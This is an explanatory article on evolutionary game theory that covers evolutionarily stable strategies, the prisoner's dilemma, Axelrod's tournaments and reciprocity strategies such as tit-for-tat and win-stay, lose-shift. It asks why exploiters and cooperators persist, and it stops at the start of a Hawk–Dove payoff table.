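# Evolutionarily stable strategies and the persistence of exploitation

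## What exploitation and evolutionary stability mean

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a way of behaving that no rare alternative can displace by natural selection once nearly everyone in a population uses it. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea to a wide audience in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. The concept belongs to evolutionary game theory, the study of situations in which the success of an individual's behaviour depends on what others do. Economists, anthropologists and philosophers now use it too.

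Cooperation is one of those situations. When some individuals reduce their own fitness to help others, those who accept the help without giving any do better. Why, then, have exploiters not taken over? And if something keeps them in check, why has selection not eliminated them? The ESS seems suited to both questions because it was developed to explain why some behaviours persist and others do not, but how much it helps depends on exactly what one wants to explain.

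### Exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma

Exploitation here means gaining from a partner's cooperation while returning less, so that the partner is worse off than if both had cooperated. A cooperator gives something up to benefit a partner. A defector takes such benefits without giving anything up. Neither term implies a motive, so even a bacterium can be a cooperator or a defector.

The standard model is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players meet once and each chooses without knowing what the other will do. Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, gives a version with money. Two people each decide, separately and anonymously, whether to give the other 15 dollars at a cost of 5 dollars to themselves. If both give, each ends up 10 dollars better off. But whatever the other person does, each does better by keeping the 5 dollars, and if both reason that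 way, neither gains anything.

Game theorists write the four payoffs as T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector). With the customary numbers, the payoff to the player choosing the row is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
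| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. A further requirement, that R exceed the average of T and S, rules out games in which two players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. Here that average is 2.5, which is less than the 3 each player gets from steady cooperation.

In this game, exploitation happens only when a defector meets a cooperator, and the defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Two defectors get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating, but this isn't exploitation because neither has gained from the other's cooperation. The definition compares the partner's payoff with what it would get under mutual cooperation, not with what it would get if left alone. In longer interactions, a partner can therefore do better than it would under mutual defection and still be exploited.

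### A puzzle about fighting

Maynard Smith and Price (1973) introduced the ESS in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* to explain why animals with dangerous weapons so often don't use them on each other, rather than to explain exploitation. In many snake species, the males wrestle without biting. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously but don't attack when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. The accepted explanation at the time was that unrestrained fighting would injure too many animals and endanger the species.

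That explanation has a flaw. An animal that ignored the rules and killed its rivals would leave more offspring than its restrained neighbours, so the readiness to kill should spread, even if it eventually drove the species extinct. Selection among whole groups might sometimes outweigh this, but Maynard Smith and Price thought it could do so only in rather special circumstances, so they looked for an advantage to the individual.

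The initial idea was Price's. He had sent *Nature* a long manuscript about antlers and combat, which Maynard Smith refereed. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023), Maynard Smith reviewed it favourably but suggested cuts, after which Price put the manuscript aside and Maynard Smith began working on the subject himself. Their joint paper came out years later.

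Its main model was a computer simulation of five fighting strategies, with 2,000 contests for every possible pairing. Hawk always used dangerous tactics. Mouse never used them and fled as soon as an opponent did. Bully attacked but backed down when an opponent fought back. Retaliator fought harmlessly unless the opponent used dangerous tactics, and then responded in kind. Prober-Retaliator behaved much the same, but occasionally tried a dangerous blow and kept attacking if the opponent did not retaliate. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points per contest and a Mouse 19.5, so Mice could spread. In a population of Retaliators, no strategy averaged more than the Retaliators' own 29.0. Restraint could therefore benefit the individual that showed it, and explaining it did not require an appeal to the good of the species.

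The 1973 model has not aged well as an account of real fights, though the paper's definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy has lasted much better. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, conclude that what matters most is how much future reproduction an animal has to lose, not the threat of retaliation. For example, newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony. Leimar and McNamara also point out that the Hawk–Dove game, which many writers trace to the 1973 paper, is not the model in it.

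### The two conditions

Suppose individuals in a large population pair off at random. Nearly all of them use a resident strategy I, and a small share, ε, use a mutant strategy J. E(I,J) is the payoff to an I-player who meets a J-player. Payoffs represent reproductive success, so biologists don't have to put money, injury and death on one scale, which is a persistent problem when game theory is applied to humans.

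Each individual meets a resident with probability 1 − ε and a mutant with probability ε. Average payoffs are therefore:

Residents: (1 − ε) E(I,I) + ε E(I,J)

Mutants: (1 − ε) E(J,I) + ε E(J,J)

Subtracting one from the other, residents are ahead by

(1 − ε) [E(I,I) − E(J,I)] + ε [E(I,J) − E(J,J)].

When mutants are very rare, ε is close to zero and almost everything depends on how the two strategies fare against residents. Only if they fare equally well there does the part multiplied by ε decide the matter. This is in essence how Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, argued for the definition. A strategy I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, either

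E(I,I) > E(J,I),

or

E(I,I) = E(J,I) and E(I,J) > E(J,J).

This means the resident either does better than the mutant against residents, or ties with the mutant against residents and does better against mutants.

How rare mutants must be for an ESS to resist them varies from game to game, and the threshold is sometimes low. In a coordination game of Sigmund's, two players who both choose A get 2 each and two who both choose B get 1 each, but when an A-player meets a B-player, the A-player loses 100 and the B-player gets 0. A is an ESS, but by the formula above, A-players do better only while 2(1 − ε) exceeds 101ε, or while fewer than 2 in 103 individuals play B. Above this "invasion barrier" of just under 2%, B takes over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) reports a proof that every ESS has an invasion barrier above zero that holds against all possible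 mutants, provided only one invades at a time.

The condition for ties can look like a technicality. It isn't, as a very small game shows. Let the payoffs be 1 everywhere except where two mutants meet, and call that entry x:

| | Against a resident | Against a mutant |
|---|---|---|
| **Resident** | 1 | 1 |
| **Mutant** | 1 | x |

Residents always earn 1, and mutants earn 1 + ε(x − 1). Against residents the two strategies tie, whatever x is.

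With x = 2, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia, mutants do better than residents as soon as they begin to meet one another. At a share of 1% they average 1.01 against the residents' 1, and the gap widens as they spread. Maynard Smith and Price justified the condition by pointing out that a mutant that only equals the residents can become more common by chance, until mutants meet often enough to matter. With x = 0, mutants do worse when they meet one another, so selection removes them and the resident is an ESS despite the tie. With x = 1, the two strategies always earn the same payoff, so selection neither removes the mutant nor promotes it.

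A Nash equilibrium, the basic solution concept of ordinary game theory, is a choice of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. The resident strategy played against itself is a Nash equilibrium for all three values of x, because a player gets 1 whether or not it deviates. The equilibrium would be strict if a lone deviator always lost by changing, so it is not strict in any of the three cases. A resident strategy is neutrally stable if no rare mutant does better, though some may do equally well and spread by chance. Every strategy that forms a strict equilibrium with itself is an ESS, every ESS is neutrally stable, and every neutrally stable strategy is in Nash equilibrium with itself, but none of the converses holds.

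In their 1973 paper, Maynard Smith and Price misapplied the distinction they had just drawn when they called Retaliator an ESS, while noting that Mouse did equally well in a Retaliator population. In their table, Retaliator and Mouse each score 29.0 against both itself and the other, so Retaliator is only neutrally stable. Mouse can therefore drift upwards among Retaliators. Once Mouse exceeds about 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliator, which does well against Mice, scores higher than Retaliator and replaces it as the main type.

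### How strategies spread

An ESS is a condition on payoffs. It contains no account of how a population moves, a lack that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Evolutionarily stable strategy* entry records as a major criticism. The usual remedy is the replicator equation, under which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. If xᵢ is the share of strategy i, Wᵢ its current payoff and W̄ the average, then

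dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Wᵢ − W̄).

Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) note in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* that the replicator equation is still the most widely used equation in the field, half a century after its introduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a result that the same equation emerges if each player compares payoffs with a randomly chosen other and, when the other did better, copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. So the equation can describe not only births and deaths but also people who imitate success, provided they imitate in roughly that way.

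For two strategies, A and B, with A at share x, the equation reduces to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(W_A − W_B),

and the outcome turns on how each strategy fares when it is rare. Let a = E(A,B) − E(B,B), the edge of a rare A among B-players, and b = E(B,A) − E(A,A), the edge of a rare B among A-players. Setting aside exact ties, there are four possibilities.

| Rare A among B (a) | Rare B among A (b) | Outcome |
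|---|---|---|
| gains | loses | A takes over |
| loses | gains | B takes over |
| gains | gains | Both persist, with A settling at a share of a/(a + b) |
| loses | loses | A wins if it starts above a share of a/(a + b), and B wins if A starts below it |

The coordination game with the hundred-point penalty is of the last kind, with the threshold for A at 101/103. Sigmund's example of coexistence is the "snowdrift" game, in which two players get 40 dollars each if one of them pays a 30-dollar fee or they split it equally. A rare contributor among shirkers gains 10 dollars, since nobody gets anything unless someone pays. A rare shirker among contributors gains 15 by avoiding half the fee. The population settles at 10/25, or 40%, contributors. When a strategy's success depends on how common it and its rivals are, as it does here, this is called frequency dependence.

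The ESS conditions and the replicator equation mostly agree on which states are stable. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) derives the two ESS conditions from the replicator equation for a resident and a single rare invader, and shows that a population at an ESS returns to it after a small disturbance. But some states are stable under the replicator equation without meeting the ESS conditions.

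In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector earns 1 against defectors and a cooperator earns 0, so defection meets the stricter of the two conditions and is an ESS. Against cooperators, a cooperator earns 3 and a defector earns 5, so cooperation is not an ESS. Mixed strategies, which choose at random, also fail. If residents cooperate with probability q, they average 1 + 3q − q² against each other, while a mutant that always defects averages 1 + 4q against them. The mutant's advantage is q + q², which is positive for any q above zero, so defection is the only ESS.

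The replicator equation leads to the same conclusion in more detail. If a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 3x and defectors earn 1 + 4x. Defectors therefore earn 1 + x more at every value of x, so cooperation declines from any starting point except a population of only cooperators, which stays unchanged until a defector appears. As cooperation declines, the average payoff, 1 + 3x − x², falls from 3 towards 1. Both types earn less, but no individual ever gains by switching to cooperation.

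### What an ESS does not guarantee

That decline shows that a stable strategy need not be good for the group. Maynard Smith gave an even starker example in contests of pure display, where the animals never touch and whichever persists longer takes the prize. Very short contests would be best for the group, but at the ESS persistence times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution. The average contestant gains nothing, because the two rivals together lose as much by persisting as the prize is worth.

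A game can have more than one ESS. In the coordination game, A and B are both stable, and where a population starts determines which one it ends up with. A game may also have no ESS. In an appendix to Maynard Smith's paper, John Haigh proved that a game with two strategies always has an ESS, trivial ties aside, and then constructed one with three strategies that has none. A simulated population playing such a game cycled without settling. Stability is also always relative to a list of alternatives. The 1973 simulation tested Retaliator against four rivals, and a sixth strategy might have beaten it.

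A population may never even reach an ESS. Leimar and McNamara treat this as a separate test, called convergence stability: selection must bring a population that is slightly away from the strategy back to it. A made-up example shows how an ESS can fail this test. Two partners put effort into a joint project, and each receives three times the product of their efforts minus the square of its own effort. If everyone else contributes zero, a mutant contributing 0.1 receives nothing from the project and loses 0.01, so zero effort is an ESS. But if everyone contributes 0.1, each nets 0.02, while a mutant contributing 0.11 nets 0.0209. Selection then favours more effort, so a population that starts anywhere above zero moves further away, even though one already at zero would stay there.

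### A population of defectors has no victims

Defection is evolutionarily stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but this does not imply that exploitation persists. Once everybody defects, everybody earns 1, because there are no cooperators left to exploit for the payoff of 5.

The amount of exploitation in a population can fall even as the amount of defection rises. With random pairing and a share x of cooperators, a fraction 2x(1 − x) of all meetings bring a cooperator together with a defector. This fraction is about 2% when 99% of the population cooperate, rises to half when the population is evenly split, and falls back to about 2% when only 1% cooperate. A defector's income exceeds what it would earn in a population of defectors by 4 times x, so this surplus disappears along with the cooperators who provide it.

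The ESS analysis of the one-shot game explains the absence of cooperation. It predicts that exploitation will surge while cooperators remain and then stop. Where exploiters and exploited coexist over many generations, something must either stop the defectors from driving out the cooperators or keep replacing the cooperators they drive out.

Exploitation could persist for several reasons. The payoffs may not be those of a prisoner's dilemma. If each type does better when it is rare, as in the snowdrift game or Hawk–Dove, exploiters and exploited can settle into a stable mixture, and the theory then predicts that exploiters persist. Alternatively, the population may never settle. Defectors could give way to cautious cooperators, such as tit-for-tat players, who cooperate first and then copy their partner's last move. These could give way to more trusting cooperators, who let defectors back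 in. Exploitation would then keep returning even though no exploitative strategy is stable.

In repeated interactions, an extortionate player can cooperate just often enough that its partner does best by cooperating, while keeping the larger share of the gains. The partner survives because it still receives some of them. Unequal roles can have a similar effect, since the same strategy may involve taking in one role and yielding in another. Maynard Smith showed that a rule awarding every contest to the first arrival can be an ESS even when arriving first gives no advantage in a fight, and that the opposite rule can be one too.

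The last possibility is that the cause lies outside the game, and victims keep arriving for reasons unrelated to the payoff of being a victim. For a proof, Hofbauer and Sigmund add a small constant inflow of every strategy to the replicator equation. If this is done to the prisoner's dilemma at a rate of 0.01, cooperators stay at about 1% of the population. They do worse than defectors in every generation, but the inflow keeps replacing them.

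Maynard Smith and Price had noticed a more natural version. In their simulation, Prober-Retaliator gets an average payoff of 56.7 against Mouse, and Mouse gets 17.2, compared with 29.0 each when two Mice meet. If restraint counts as cooperation, this is exploitation by the definition above. Selection should keep Mice scarce, but Maynard Smith and Price noted that any real population contains young, senile, diseased and injured animals that behave like Mouse regardless of their genes. When these animals make up more than about 7% of the population, probing for weakness does better than plain retaliation.

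## The view that repeated dealings can stabilise either defection or reciprocity

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a defector collects its 5 points and never meets its victim again. Many partners do meet again, however, and a player who expects to can make its future cooperation depend on what its partner does now. Biologists call this mechanism direct reciprocity, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton built a theory on it in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). An exploiter gains from its first defection, but if its partner then stops cooperating, the exploiter loses what it could have earned from later cooperation, and this loss outweighs the gain when the relationship is likely to last.

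Reciprocity works only if the players don't know when the relationship will end. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) explains why. Suppose both players know that round 200 is the last. Nobody can retaliate against a defection in that round, so both defect. What happens in round 199 then has no effect on round 200, so both defect in round 199 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Modellers avoid this by assuming that after every round the game continues with a fixed continuation probability, δ. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), or 10 when δ = 0.9.

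### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, recalled that he came to game theory through international politics, especially the risk of nuclear war. To find out how to play the repeated game well, he asked game theorists to submit computer programs to play it. His first tournament had 14 entries. Each played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that cooperated at random half the time. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat (TFT), had the highest average score. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, with 62 entries and the random program, which TFT also won. This time he fixed the lengths of the games in advance, from 63 to 308 rounds, without telling the entrants.

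TFT's win was surprising because it never defects more often than its partner, so it can at best draw with them. It won by scoring well with many cooperative partners while losing little to the others. García and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that a different set of opponents could have led to a very different outcome.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code for the 63 strategies running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. TFT won 63% of the replays. A program by Otto Borufsen, which behaves much like TFT but can break out of long runs of retaliation, won 31%, so Axelrod might well have announced a different winner with other random numbers.

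The mix of programs also suited TFT. Entrants to the second tournament knew what had won the first, and many of them designed programs that resembled TFT or cooperated well with it. On average, players cooperated in 75% of their moves. When Knight and colleagues mixed the original programs with 209 newer ones, strategies trained by machine learning took most of the top places. These strategies cooperated with each other but seem to have exploited weaker opponents. The best original entry, Borufsen's, came sixteenth.

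### When exploitation stops paying

TFT did well against a mixed field in the tournaments, but this does not show that it is evolutionarily stable. The simplest test of its stability compares it with ALLD, which always defects, and ALLC, which always cooperates.

With δ = 0.9, two TFT players cooperate throughout and earn 3 points in each of 10 expected rounds, or 30 in all. When a TFT player meets an ALLD player, the defector gets 5 in the first round and the TFT player gets 0. After that both defect, for 1 point each in the 9 further rounds they can expect, so the totals are 14 and 9. The full table of expected payoffs to the player choosing the row is:

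| | Against TFT | Against ALLC | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **ALLC** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **ALLD** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

ALLD exploits ALLC in every round but TFT only in the first. Against a TFT player it earns 4 points more than it would against another defector, and 16 points less than it would have earned by cooperating. A rare ALLD player in a TFT population therefore averages 14 while the TFT players average 30, and selection removes it.

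How long must a relationship last for this to work? A TFT player earns R/(1 − δ) with its own kind. A defector earns T in the first round and P in every later one, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that defecting brings no advantage as long as

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

A subtler mutant could defect and cooperate in alternate rounds. TFT answers each defection with one of its own, so the mutant receives T, S, T, S and so on, which adds up to (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). This is no better than steady cooperation as long as

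δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

At δ = 0.9, alternating earns about 26.3, which is better than ALLD's 14 but still less than 30.

ALLD and the alternator are the only mutants that need checking. TFT responds only to its partner's last move, so the partner is always in one of two situations. In the first, the partner has just cooperated or the game is starting, and TFT is about to cooperate. In the second, the partner has just defected, and TFT is about to defect. If defecting in the first situation is advantageous, the best move in the second is either to defect again, as ALLD does, or to cooperate, as the alternator does. So when δ exceeds 2/3, no mutant does better against TFT than TFT does. But ALLC does equally well, so TFT is neutrally stable rather than an ESS, and ALLC players can become more common in a TFT population by chance.

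### Defection is stable too

In an ALLD population, a lone TFT player cooperates once, gets nothing for it and defects from then on. It earns 9 while the defectors around it earn 10, and that difference is enough for selection to remove it. Raising δ doesn't help, because it stays one point behind however long the games go on.

Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. García and van Veelen cite a much more general result, the folk theorem. Under this theorem, any pair of average payoffs that the game allows can arise in equilibrium if both players get at least the mutual-defection payoff and δ is high enough. The outcome a population reaches depends largely on where it starts.

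If TFT players make up a share x of the population, the rest play ALLD, and partners pair off at random, a TFT player averages 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x, and an ALLD player averages 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x. TFT earns more when 17x > 1, so it spreads once it exceeds 1/17 of the population, or about 6%. Below that share it dies out. For games with an expected length of n rounds, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/(2n − 3). This is always above zero, but it falls as games get longer, from 1/3 for three rounds to less than 1% for a hundred.

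Axelrod and Hamilton's solution was clustering. The threshold of 1/17 assumes that a TFT player is no more likely than anyone else to meet another TFT player. If a few TFT players instead live near each other and play a share p of their games among themselves, they average 9 + 21p, however rare they are in the population as a whole. Nearly all defectors still meet only defectors and earn 10, so the TFT players do better if p exceeds 1/21, as it does when they play one game in 20 with each other. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested kinship as one way such clusters could first form, since relatives often live close together and resemble each other.

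Clustering can help reciprocators invade a population of defectors, but it doesn't help defectors (ALLD) invade a population of TFT players. A defector earns 14 from a TFT player but only 10 from another defector, so defectors who cluster do even worse than those who are scattered.

### What chance changes in a small population

The calculation so far treats the population as infinite. In a real population, a few chance births can carry a rare strategy past the threshold below which selection acts against it. In a population of 20 where everyone plays everyone else, one or two TFT players earn less than the defectors, but three earn more because each has two reciprocating partners. Chance therefore only has to increase the number of TFT players from one to three for selection to favour them.

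Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations*, calculated how likely this is. They used the Moran process, in which the population size, N, stays constant. At each step one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Fitness is 1 − w plus w times the average payoff, so w measures how much the game matters compared with everything else that affects reproduction. Without further mutation, the descendants of a single mutant eventually either die out or take over the whole population. The probability that they take over is the fixation probability,

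ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ Πᵢ gᵢ/fᵢ),

where fᵢ and gᵢ are the fitness of mutants and residents when there are i mutants. The product runs from i = 1 to k, and the sum from k = 1 to N − 1.

A mutation that does not affect fitness has a fixation probability of 1/N, because each of the N individuals is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population. If a mutant's fixation probability, ρ, is above 1/N, selection favours replacing the residents, even if it works against the mutant at first. With 20 individuals and w = 0.01, the formula gives a single TFT player among defectors (ALLD) a 6.6% chance of taking over, compared with 5% for a neutral mutant. A single defector among TFT players has only a 2.2% chance. On average, it would take about 15 TFT mutants to convert a defecting population and about 46 ALLD mutants to convert it back.

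For weak selection (w close to zero) and a large population, Nowak and colleagues found that the comparison reduces to a very simple rule. Strategy A has a better than neutral chance of replacing strategy B if

E(A,A) + 2E(A,B) > E(B,A) + 2E(B,B).

Dividing both sides by three gives the average payoffs when A makes up one third of the population. When each strategy is the best reply to itself, as here, A therefore needs an invasion threshold below 1/3, a condition known as the one-third rule. TFT's threshold is 1/17, and when TFT makes up a third of the population it averages 16 to ALLD's 11.3. TFT fails to meet the condition only if games last three rounds or fewer on average. In small populations, the condition also depends on N, because individuals don't play against themselves, so the other strategy makes up a slightly larger share of their partners. For games of ten rounds, TFT meets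 the condition when N is at least 4.

These results led Nowak and colleagues to propose a definition of evolutionary stability for finite populations. A resident strategy is stable in a population of size N if a single mutant of any other strategy has lower fitness than the residents and a fixation probability below 1/N. Under weak selection, ALLD meets the first condition against TFT but fails the second in any population of four or more. TFT meets both conditions against ALLD when N is at least 3, but it is not stable under this definition because ALLC, which earns the same payoff, has a fixation probability of exactly 1/N.

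However, much depends on selection being weak. If the game is all that matters to fitness (w = 1), a lone TFT player still has several times the neutral chance of fixation in a population of 100. In a population of 10,000 it has practically none, because hundreds of TFT players would have to accumulate by luck while selection worked against them. As N grows with w fixed, the fixation probability tends to zero, as infinite-population theory predicts. The abstract of *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* also states that the old and new definitions can give conflicting predictions for large but finite populations. The conflict matters less if one remembers that the definitions address different questions. The classical ESS definition concerns whether a rare mutant initially declines, as a TFT player does among ALLD players, while the finite-population definition also concerns how often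 the mutant eventually takes over.

### Mistakes

Real players sometimes defect by mistake, and TFT handles this badly. If one of two TFT players does so, the other retaliates in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating because its partner had cooperated. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or leave both defecting.

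*A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (LaPorte and Nowak, 2023) gives a formula for how often two players with the same strategy cooperate in the long run. If each cooperates with probability p after the other has cooperated and with probability q after the other has defected, they cooperate in a share q/(1 − p + q) of their moves. TFT with an error rate ε has p = 1 − ε and q = ε, so the share is 1/2 however small ε is. Rarer mistakes take longer to reduce cooperation to this level, but in a long enough game two TFT players average 2.25 points a round, the same as two players who choose their moves by tossing coins.

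Errors also did damage in Axelrod's tournament when Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of all intended moves at random. Average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and TFT lost its first place. Borufsen's program, which had ways to end a feud, came tenth, ahead of TFT. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the test was somewhat unfair, because the entrants might have made their programs more forgiving if they had known about the errors.

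One remedy is to forgive some defections. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after the other player defects. If q is 1/3 and players make mistakes 1% of the time, the predicted cooperation rate is 97%, compared with 50% for ordinary tit-for-tat.

Too much forgiveness invites exploitation. In a game without end and without errors, a defector earns an average of 1 + 4q a round from a GTFT player, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation if q is below 1/2. An alternator gets 5 when it defects and an average of 3q when it cooperates, so it averages (5 + 3q)/2, which is less than 3 only if q is below 1/3. At δ = 0.9 this limit falls to about 0.26, because the alternator gains immediately from defecting, while the retaliation comes in a later round that may never be played. In the donation game, where a cooperator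 pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, LaPorte and Nowak put the limit at 1 − c/b for games without end. In Sigmund's version, where a 15-dollar gift costs the giver 5 dollars, players could therefore forgive up to two thirds of defections.

Generosity is also a disadvantage when cooperation is first getting started. With δ = 0.9 and q = 1/4, a GTFT player earns only 6.75 from a defector, who earns 23 from it. GTFT must therefore make up almost 32% of the population before it can spread against ALLD, whereas TFT needs 6%. This makes TFT much better at breaking into a population of defectors, although the more forgiving GTFT is better at keeping cooperation going afterwards.

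The other well-known remedy is win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), which repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S. It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and defects otherwise. When one of two WSLS players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the one after. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported that it did unexpectedly well in long evolutionary simulations. They pointed to a second advantage besides error correction. If a WSLS player defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator (ALLC), it gets 5 and keeps defecting. This exploitation protects cooperation, because it stops ALLC players from accumulating in a WSLS population and opening the way for defectors.

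With the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) doesn't resist unconditional defection (ALLD). Against a defector, WSLS alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, exactly what two WSLS players earn. When δ is below 1, earlier payoffs count for more, so the defector gains by getting the 5 first. At δ = 0.9 it earns about 31.05 to the residents' 30. Rare errors also favour the defector in an endlessly repeated game. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* gives ALLD 2.999 a round against WSLS, and WSLS 2.995 against itself. To resist ALLD, WSLS needs a larger reward for mutual cooperation, with R above the average of T and P.

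Imhof, Nowak and Fudenberg (2007), in *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*, found the same dependence on payoffs in finite populations whose members make mistakes. When ALLD, ALLC, TFT and WSLS competed, selection favoured ALLD if the benefit of cooperation was below a critical value and WSLS if it was above. Selection never favoured TFT, but the presence of TFT lowered the critical value for WSLS. The outcome also depends on which strategies are available. According to Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, if cooperating reduces a player's own payoff only slightly, cooperation relies on GTFT among players who can react only to their partner's last move. WSLS works best if players can also take their own last move into account.

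Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) corrects errors when the players move simultaneously, but not when they take turns. In one set of payoffs for the alternating game in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, two WSLS players earn 106.5 and two tit-for-tat players earn 104.5, while two unconditional cooperators earn 190.

### How easily populations escape from defection

The two stable outcomes that Axelrod and Hamilton described also occur in models with many more strategies. LaPorte and Nowak considered every strategy that cooperates with some probability p after cooperation and q after defection. If evolution proceeds by very small changes, a population ends up either at ALLD or a close relative that never cooperates with its own kind, or at some version of GTFT. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, proved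 a general theorem about the equilibria among such strategies. In the donation game, it allows populations in which everyone defects, everyone cooperates, or players do both and any opponent would earn the same against them. When they simulated a version of the game with a third, moderately cooperative move, equilibria that used fewer moves arose more readily and tended to last longer.

How often a population ends up cooperating is much less settled. LaPorte and Nowak also let mutants differ from the residents by any amount, and replaced the residents whenever a mutant earned more against them than they earned against each other. Among strategies more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, cooperation was more common than defection in the long run only if the benefit was more than about 3.4 times the cost. Sigmund's gift has a ratio of 3, slightly below this threshold.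 García and Traulsen add that models limited to TFT, ALLC and ALLD somewhat overstate cooperation, since two of the three strategies are cooperative. Including every strategy that responds to the partner's last move lowers the level of cooperation.

The most recent simulations are far more favourable to reciprocity. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) let populations of 1,000 or more play without end. Each player occasionally switched to a random strategy and otherwise tended to copy others who had earned more. In donation games, populations reached high levels of cooperation even when the cost was 99.7% of the benefit. Cooperation depended on how often players switched at random. With 1,000 players and strong selection, the population cooperated nearly all the time if between 0.5% and 5% of players did so in each generation.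 If fewer than one in 10,000 did, it spent more time defecting than cooperating.

The invasion threshold explains this. In Nowak's simulations, a defecting population lasts until mutation produces several TFT-like players close enough together in time to support each other. This happens quickly when random switching is common but can take a very long time when it is rare. LaPorte and Nowak's model keeps everyone on the same strategy between invasions, so such groups cannot form. The 2004 finding that a lone reciprocator has difficulty converting a very large population doesn't conflict with this, because in a population of 1,000 with 1% switching, about ten players switch strategies at random in every generation.

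Nowak's result depends on the kind of new strategies that arise. In most of his simulations, mutants often had probabilities of cooperating close to 0 or 1, as TFT and ALLD do. When he drew the probabilities evenly from the whole range, populations did much worse. Populations therefore get stuck in defection mainly when new behaviour is rare or seldom takes the form of clear-cut reciprocity.

### Why exploiters and reciprocators do not stay together

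Repeated dealings can explain why exploitation fails among reciprocators and why a population of defectors may stay that way. They don't make exploiters and their victims persist together, and the payoff table shows why.

In a population of TFT, ALLC and ALLD players under the replicator equation, TFT and ALLC earn the same from each other and from their own kind. Against defectors, TFT gets 9 and ALLC gets 0, so TFT's average payoff is higher by 9 times the share of defectors. As long as any defectors remain, selection makes ALLC players, their most profitable victims, rarer relative to TFT players. A population with only ALLC and ALLD players can't settle at a mixture either, because defectors earn more whatever their share.

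That leaves TFT and ALLD, each of which does worse than the other when it is rare. They earn the same, about 10.2 on average, at the threshold where TFT players make up 1/17 of the population. With slightly more TFT players, the population moves towards full cooperation, and with slightly fewer, it moves towards full defection. Except at that exact share, exploitation occurs only while the population is moving towards one of these two outcomes.

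A steady inflow of defectors from outside could keep a few of them in a tit-for-tat (TFT) population, just as an inflow of cooperators keeps a few victims in a population of defectors. Each defector would exploit each partner once and earn less than half as much as the TFT players around it. Defectors would therefore die out without the inflow, because exploiters can sustain themselves only if they do better than their neighbours when rare.

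## The view that exploiters last as a minority

Exploiters can coexist with their victims for long only if exploiting is an advantage when exploiters are rare and stops being one when they are common. The second condition is never met in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Exploiters can last as a minority if they do well when rare and badly when common. When they are few, nearly every partner they meet is a cooperator. As they become more common, they meet each other more often, and if those meetings go badly enough, the average exploiter leaves fewer offspring than the average victim. Selection then reduces their numbers until exploiting is advantageous again. The population settles at a stable mix of exploiters and cooperators, without cycles or a supply of new victims from outside. Biologists have applied this reasoning to animals that eat food others have found, and some psychologists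 have applied it to psychopathy.

### Hawks and Doves

The standard model is the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals compete for something worth b. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove displays but retreats if attacked. Two Doves share the prize equally on average. Two Hawks fight, each wins half the time, and the loser suffers an injury that costs c. Tarnita and Traulsen write the payoffs to the animal choosing the row as follows, with the values for b = 2 and c = 8 in brackets:

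| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
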